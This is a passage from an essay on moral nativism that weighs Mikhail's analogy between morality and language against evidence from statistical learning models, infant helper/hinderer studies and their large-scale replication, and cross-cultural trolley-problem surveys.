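If innate parameters limit how languages can vary, some conceivable languages shouldn't exist. Rex gives the example of word order. Most languages put the subject first, followed by the verb and object in either order, and almost none use object-subject-verb order. A theory of moral parameters should likewise specify which moral systems are impossible.

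The variation in moral rules looks much less orderly. Rex draws on the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who notes that most societies restrict violence but that the exceptions differ in complicated ways. Various groups have permitted circumcision, piercing, flogging or human sacrifice. Many have allowed violence against women, children or members of low castes. Some communities have even adopted rules that threaten their own survival, as the Shakers, a Christian sect, did by requiring celibacy.

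One could add a parameter for each of these differences, but each new parameter gives the child another setting to learn and lets the theory rule out less. With enough parameters, setting a parameter would be no different from learning a rule.

Dwyer suggests at least one limit, which is that no normal moral being could create a rule that it is good to torture babies for fun. Prinz thinks a society could learn to do even this, and cites Roman blood sports, Phoenician child sacrifice and Greek infanticide. These examples don't refute Dwyer, because child sacrifice had a religious purpose and Roman blood sports weren't aimed at babies. But most adults feel protective towards babies, which could explain the absence of such a rule without any moral grammar.

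Mikhail instead denied that morality varies as much as critics like Prinz believe, and argued that it varies much less than language does. Someone who grows up speaking English typically can't tell where one word ends and the next begins in Japanese or Arabic, let alone whether a sentence is grammatical. Nothing similar happens in morality. For example, people from different cultures have similar intuitions about a man who shoots someone he has mistaken for a tree trunk.

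Rex objects that languages can be mutually unintelligible without differing in grammar, since two languages could have identical grammars and completely different words. A Portuguese speaker who can't read will understand "João foi ao mercado" ("João went to the market") when it is spoken but not when it is written, although the grammar is the same. This is a good objection to using intelligibility as a measure of variation, but it doesn't affect the example of the tree trunk, which is some evidence that people everywhere distinguish accidents from intended harms.

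But this reply also makes parameters less useful to Mikhail. Linguists proposed them to reconcile a universal grammar with the great diversity of languages. If there is little moral diversity to explain, a set of shared principles might be enough without parameters.

Hauser seems to have been more attached to the idea of parameters. Although he and his colleagues said that the analogy could do without them, Hauser (2008), in a lecture that November, still described cultures as selecting from options that biology provides. He applied this to languages (Korean or French), music (Bach or the Beatles), morality (permissible or punishable killings) and technology (spears or missiles). It's hard to see what options biology would provide for missiles. An account this broad may be true in the sense that human nature limits what cultures can invent, but it doesn't identify any moral parameters.

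Other nativists claim more cautiously that people everywhere have the same basic moral dispositions, and that moral systems differ in content because societies combine these dispositions differently. This view fits the evidence better, though it resembles a list of shared dispositions more than a set of parameters. Rex and Abrantes (2016) reach a similar position in *Moral Nativism*. They find little evidence that moral judgments follow a model of principles and parameters, but think the ease with which people learn moral rules suggests that the brain is somehow prepared to learn them.

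Dupoux and Jacob's case is strongest on this question, because nobody has produced a moral parameter with a few settings that predicts which moral systems exist.

### Is there a universal grammar of language?

Both sides compared morality with a disputed theory of language. Evans and Levinson (2009) argued that human languages vary at every level of structure, and that no other species' communication system varies as much. If they are right, a few innate settings don't account for the differences between languages either.

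In *Is the Language Faculty Nonlinguistic?*, Ansaldo and Enfield (2016) write that some linguists who believe in an innate language faculty think it has a rich and specific set of principles, while others think it contains very little. Those who reject such a faculty say that decades of searching have found nothing. *Human Linguisticality and the Building Blocks of Languages* (2020) accepts that the human capacity for language has a biological basis, but criticizes Chomskyan linguists for rarely specifying exactly which grammatical categories they take to be innate. Mikhail's critics have made much the same criticism about moral principles.

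This dispute weakens one of Dupoux and Jacob's contrasts, because disorderly variation would no longer distinguish morality from language. But it weakens Mikhail's case more. The analogy was attractive partly because linguists seemed to have shown how an innate system could produce both universal features and diversity. If they haven't, moral psychologists can't rely on that result. The minimal view of the language faculty doesn't help them much either, since it leaves very little to compare morality with.

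### How close does the analogy need to be?

Kürthy thinks critics have paid too much attention to the differences between language and morality. In his view, moral psychologists should follow linguists in separating competence from performance, looking for the principles behind people's judgments, and testing those principles against new cases. They can do this even if morality isn't modular, has no syntax, and varies in ways that parameters don't explain.

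Prinz has suggested that vision or the control of movement might be just as good a model for morality as language. Kürthy answers that no one has developed a "motor analogy" into a way of studying morality, whereas the linguistic analogy has already been developed into one. He also argues that the linguistic analogy draws attention to the difference between judging that an act is good and behaving well, which the alternatives might obscure. Chimpanzees, for instance, may comfort one another without judging that they ought to. Prinz himself has praised the linguistic analogy for drawing attention to this difference.

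This is a sensible defence of a research method, and Mikhail's trolley experiments show that the method can produce interesting results. But its usefulness doesn't establish whether moral principles are innate. Even if children need innate help to learn syntax, it doesn't follow that they need it to learn that hitting people is wrong, so Mikhail's argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus must rest on evidence about moral learning alone. Kürthy avoids this problem by defending a version of the analogy that doesn't depend on that argument, and so doesn't require a universal moral grammar.

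## What has later evidence shown about whether moral principles are innate?

Mikhail defended the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus in a short chapter, *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), which replied to Chandra Sripada. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Young children apply a certain moral distinction.
2. To learn it from experience alone, they would need evidence of a particular kind.
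3. They don't get that evidence.

If all this is true, something in the child's mind must supply the distinction, or at least steer the child towards it.

### What children know and what adults tell them

There is good evidence that young children make subtle moral distinctions. Besides the examples of intention and pyjamas, Mikhail has pointed to studies in which four- and five-year-olds punished main culprits and accomplices differently. Five- and six-year-olds excuse people who were mistaken about the facts, such as a boy who takes a coat because he thinks it is his, but not people who were mistaken about morality, such as a boy who takes a coat because he thinks stealing is fine.

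Children also give adult-like answers to trolley cases. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) cite experiments in which four- and five-year-olds judged harm used as a means to be worse than harm that was a side effect. Parents tell children not to hit, but they don't teach them this distinction, and most adults probably couldn't, since few can state the principle behind their own verdicts. Mikhail thinks innate knowledge must explain how children can make judgments that they weren't taught to make.

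The critics reply that children get far more moral instruction than grammatical instruction. Parents often approve of ungrammatical sentences, but they usually say something when a child bites someone. Rex cites an estimate by the psychologist Martin Hoffman that parents correct children between two and ten about 50 times a day, or more than 15,000 times a year. Parents also give reasons, often by pointing out how the other child feels. Children hear stories in which good behaviour is rewarded, and they quarrel over toys until someone proposes a rule such as "I cut, you choose". Kim Sterelny argues that adults organise much of this experience so that children will learn from it.

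But as Rex acknowledges, showing that children receive a lot of information doesn't show that they receive enough to learn moral rules. Children also hear a great deal of language, yet professional linguists, who have far more data on English than any child, still can't fully work out the rules that a five-year-old has mastered. Mikhail's argument works in the same way only if the moral rules are similarly hard to discover.

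Sripada thinks moral principles aren't innate. Children have to learn fairly concrete rules, such as to share their toys, not to hit other children and to respect their elders, and adults state these rules outright. Children couldn't learn syntax this way, because nobody knows how to state most of its rules.

Dwyer, Hauser and the philosopher Bryce Huebner answer that the stated rules are too crude. A child who hears "always keep your promises" somehow learns when it is all right to break one. Rex replies that parents' explanations are less crude. A child who hears "don't push him, you'll hurt him" has learned what the rule is for, and could work out that it is fine to push him out of the way of a bicycle.

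This explains many exceptions well, but not double effect. A child who thinks the rule is meant to prevent people from getting hurt should want Ian to throw the man off the footbridge, since five people will otherwise die. So double effect is still Mikhail's best example, and most of what children learn about hitting, sharing and promising is a poor example.

### A statistical learner

Critics of nativism need to show how a child could use ordinary corrections to learn a rule nobody has stated. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, try to do this for the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. They rely on the "size principle", which psychologists had used to explain how children learn words. If two hypotheses fit the examples, a rational learner should favour the one that covers fewer possibilities, and favour it more strongly as examples accumulate.

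Suppose a girl is trying to work out her family's rule about messes. A narrow rule would forbid only making a mess, while a wide rule would also forbid leaving one that somebody else made. Suppose also that there are ten equally common ways to break the wide rule. Five are acts, such as spilling juice, and five are failures to act, such as walking past spilled juice. Only the five acts break the narrow rule.

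If the family has the narrow rule, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the next violation she sees will be spilt juice. If it has the wide rule, the chance is 1 in 10. So when her father scolds someone for spilling juice, the odds in favour of the narrow rule double. They also double when he scolds someone for any other act, so after *n* examples, all of them acts, she should multiply her original odds by 2ⁿ. If she began with no preference, she should think the narrow rule 67% likely after one example and 97% likely after five. She infers, without being told, that she may leave other people's messes alone, because under the wide rule she would have expected to hear somebody scolded for leaving one.

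This inference assumes that the corrections are a fair sample of the violations. But parents may notice spilt juice more often than they notice a child walking past it. If 90% of corrections would concern acts even under the wide rule, each example multiplies the odds by only 1.11, and the child learning the rule needs about 33 examples to become as confident as she was after five. On Hoffman's estimate, children receive more corrections than that in a day, although those corrections would concern many different rules.

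In *Rational rules*, Nichols adds that people who have learned several rules about acts come to expect a new rule to be about acts too. They would therefore need less evidence for each further rule.

A similar approach might explain what children do when no rule covers a case. In the experiments in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people who learned only prohibitions tended to assume anything else was allowed, while people who learned only permissions tended to assume anything else was forbidden. People who learned one of each usually still assumed other acts were allowed, though less often if an act might be harmful. The rules they learned affected their assumptions about new cases, but they also seemed to start with a bias towards liberty. The experiments don't show where that bias came from.

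These accounts considerably weaken Mikhail's argument, because they show that a learner can acquire a rule without hearing it stated or seeing an explicit counterexample to its rivals. But the girl in the example had to think of both rules before she could compare them, so she must already have understood the difference between making a mess and leaving one. Mikhail has objected that Nichols's theory leaves parts of moral learning unexplained, and Nichols admits this.

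It is also unclear whether the size principle could explain how people learn the principle of double effect. Parents often scold children for side effects, as when a boy knocks over a glass while reaching for a biscuit. A learner who saw such examples would have little reason to think that only intended harms break the rule. Nichols's earlier proposal, which combines a rule against killing with a general ability to compare outcomes, seems more promising here.

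The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, goes further and tries to explain moral concern itself without an innate moral faculty. He draws on research showing that rats learn a maze by building a mental map that doesn't depend on where they are standing. While they rest, their brain activity sometimes traces shortcuts they have never taken. Railton thinks infants build similar models of people. A baby depends on adults and needs to predict what they will do, which is easier if it represents their goals, and what helps or hurts them, from their point of view as well as its own. Together with empathy, this could lead children to care about harm to others and to judge it somewhat impartially.

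Railton also argues that an innate grammar wouldn't remove the need for such learning. A rule against intentional harm is useless to a child who can't yet recognise harm or intention, so children must first learn to sort their experience in morally relevant ways. This is a fair objection to the view that innate rules would be enough, which Mikhail doesn't hold. His conversion rules are supposed to do the sorting, but he then has to say which of those are innate too.

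Railton's theory is better than Mikhail's at explaining how people come to reject the moral views they grew up with, but it is much less specific about trolley cases, for which Railton relies on informal polls of students. He also accepts that every learner starts with some unlearned dispositions, so he and Mikhail disagree mainly about how many there are and whether any are specifically moral. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) goes further than Railton and argues that even the mental processes people use to grasp norms develop through social learning.

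### What do babies prefer?

Babies have had much less time to learn than four-year-olds, so evidence of moral judgment in babies would support the nativists. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character that tried twice to climb a hill and fell back. On the third attempt, either a "helper" pushed it up or a "hinderer" pushed it down. When the experimenters then offered the infants both the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper.

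The ten-month-olds also looked longer when the climber went to sit with the hinderer, as if this surprised them, but the six-month-olds didn't. Jacob and Dupoux suggested that the younger infants might have lacked emotional cues, because the climber never seemed pleased or upset.

Jacob and Dupoux also noticed that the hinderer both frustrated the climber's goal and shoved the climber roughly down a slope, so the infants might have been reacting to either. Hindering someone doesn't always harm him, since one can hinder a person to stop him from hurting himself. They thought that separate systems might handle hindering and harming, and compared this with early knowledge of number. Infants have one system for keeping track of a few objects and another for estimating large amounts, and neither represents numbers as a mathematician understands them. On this basis, they suggested that morality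 rests on several systems that are not themselves moral.

Jacob and Dupoux credited much of the progress in developmental psychology to the assumption that infants have genetically determined learning systems for particular subjects, so they weren't arguing that babies start with a blank slate.

A much larger study has since cast doubt on the original result. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, repeated the hill experiment with 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, in 37 laboratories on five continents. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Of the infants who saw a helper and a hinderer, 49% chose the helper, about what random choice would produce. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the character that pushed it up, which also didn't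 differ reliably from chance.

The researchers had to exclude almost half of the infants, leaving 567, and the study tested only one procedure. Infants might still prefer helpers in other situations, or start to do so later. But the original experiment found a nearly unanimous preference among 28 infants, and it is hard to see how a preference that strong could vanish in a sample 20 times as large. The hill experiment should no longer count as evidence for an innate moral sense. Railton had also cited this line of research, as evidence that infants learn to evaluate people, so the failure to replicate it weakens both sides' arguments.

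*Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) reviews other experiments, used to argue for an early sense of fairness, in which infants watch someone hand out strawberries or toys. Infants typically look longer when one recipient gets more than the other. They don't when a screen lifts to reveal shares that are already unequal, or when the recipients are lifeless objects, so they seem to care about how an agent treats others and not just about symmetry.

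Infants also appear to take intentions into account. In two studies, nine-month-olds and four-month-olds preferred a distributor who tried and failed to divide things equally to one who tried and failed to divide them unequally. In another, ten-month-olds looked longer when an onlooker who had seen an unfair distribution rewarded the person responsible. When the onlooker couldn't have seen it, the infants showed no clear expectation.

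These controls rule out some simple explanations, and parents have had little time to teach fairness to a four-month-old. But babies can learn what usually happens without being taught, and looking longer at something shows at most that they didn't expect it. Surian and colleagues distinguish expecting or preferring fairness from a sense that people are obliged to be fair, and call obligation very difficult to assess in infants. The best evidence they offer is that infants connect fair and unfair acts with praise and scolding, but by 15 months infants have heard plenty of both.

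Some nativists also distinguish between preferring helpful behaviour and evaluating it morally. Matthias Mahlmann (2023) insists on this distinction in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, which defends a version of moral grammar. By that standard, an infant's reaching for a toy isn't a moral judgment. Even if infants judge acts to be unfair, this would support an innate principle of equal treatment, not the rules about battery and double effect in Mikhail's model.

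### Trolley cases around the world

If moral grammar is universal, people everywhere should make the same distinctions between trolley cases. Researchers have now tested this on a large scale.

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published a study in which 70,000 people in 42 countries judged three cases on a website. On average across countries, 81% supported the sacrifice in a case like Bystander, 72% in one like Loop track and 51% in one like Footbridge. Support followed the same order in every country, but the rates differed considerably. People were less willing to make the sacrifice in countries where it is harder to leave old relationships and form new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there have more reason to avoid seeming like a dangerous friend.

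The 51% for Footbridge is also far above the 10% in Mikhail's data. Differences in the question and in who answered it may explain much of this gap, but it shows that the absolute rates are weak evidence about a fixed grammar.

Arutyunova and colleagues compared 327 Russians with 332 people from the United States, Britain and Canada. Each participant judged 30 dilemmas in which one death would save five people, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). In both groups, men and women judged harmful acts worse than harmful omissions, harms used as a means worse than side effects, and harms by physical contact worse than harms without it. Western men were more willing than Russian men to approve of the sacrifice, but the women in the two groups didn't differ. In both groups, older people approved less than younger people. The differences were larger in an earlier comparison that they cite,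 in which 81% of Americans, 63% of Russians and 52% of Chinese participants approved of the sacrifice in a standard trolley case.

Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested two features separately with 27,502 people in 45 countries: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether the agent used personal force. Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the West, it mattered more when the harm was a means, as Greene had found in the United States, but the results on this point were inconclusive in the other two groups. So the clearest universal in this study is the effect of personal force, which isn't part of the principle of double effect. Mikhail could reply that grabbing and pushing someone adds further batteries, but he would again need his assumption that several violations seem worse than one.

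Most participants in these studies had access to the internet, and many had probably met similar stories before, so smaller communities are especially informative. Arutyunova and colleagues describe a study in which rural Maya, like Western participants, judged harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect. Unlike Western participants, the Maya judged harmful acts and omissions to be about equally bad. This suggests that the distinction between doing and allowing depends partly on culture, which fits Nichols's theory that people learn it. Both groups distinguished means from side effects, though one community can't show that this distinction is universal.

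Another study found that small-scale societies varied considerably in how much weight they gave to intentions. The researchers concluded that the modern emphasis on intention may be a product of cultural evolution. This poses a problem for Mikhail, because his evidence from children and his principle of double effect both rely heavily on intention.

If people in 42 countries rank the same three cases in the same order, the ranking is unlikely to come from Catholic theology or Anglo-American law. But a ranking of averages doesn't show that most individuals follow the same rule. The nine-point gap between Awad's first two cases could arise if nine people in a hundred judged them differently and the other 91 gave the same answer to both.

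A moral judgment can be universal without being innate. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, points out that most cultures have fire, weapons, clothing and marriage, because people everywhere face similar problems and have similar abilities to solve them. Any society that let its members attack each other freely would struggle to survive, so we would expect rules against violence even if nobody were born with them. He concludes that a nativist must show that a moral rule is universal, that no other explanation of its universality is plausible, and that the mental mechanisms behind it are specific to morality.

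Prinz also doubts that any universal rule against harm exists. Because societies allow so many kinds of violence, he thinks they share only the platitude that one should harm people when the benefits outweigh the costs. The trolley studies count against this. In Footbridge the benefit is four extra lives, yet about half of Awad's participants and nearly all of Mikhail's rejected the sacrifice. Whatever its origin, these participants' objection to harm seems to involve more than comparing costs and benefits.

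Prinz and Mikhail also mean different things by "innate". Prinz calls a trait innate only if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to it, whereas Mikhail requires only that the structure of the mind largely determine its form. Suppose that all humans feel empathy and can tell means from side effects, and that these general abilities lead people everywhere to dislike the use of a person as a means. Mikhail could call this dislike innate and Prinz could deny it, while both agreed on the facts. The cross-cultural findings fit this possibility well, but they give little support to the stronger claim of a dedicated moral faculty.

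### Nativism since 2020

Mikhail has since broadened his case. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) treated harmful battery and its elements as building blocks of moral cognition, and connected them with Darwin's view that the moral sense evolved from the social instincts of other animals. His most recent general statement is *Moral Intuitions and Moral Nativism* (2020), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Moral Psychology*. It relies on the same two arguments as the 2007 article and largely the same kinds of evidence, but adds studies of infants and of compassion and altruism in humans and other primates.

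Much of this would also fit a less ambitious nativism. People could inherit empathy, for example, without inheriting moral rules. The chapter also came out before the ManyBabies results. Sterelny rejects the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for morality but thinks our capacity for normative thought is probably an evolutionary adaptation, so one can accept that morality has an evolved basis without accepting a moral grammar.

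Mikhail and Nichols have since worked together on how people go beyond the rules they learn. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) studied this in adults and children in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, and *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) continues the work, covering what people infer about obligations as well as permissions and prohibitions. Such experiments could help settle the dispute if researchers varied the examples children receive. If the children's assumptions about new cases changed with the examples, as adults' did in 2018, that would favour statistical learning. If children kept making the same assumption despite evidence against it, Mikhail would have a better argument for an innate principle than any he has drawn from trolley cases.
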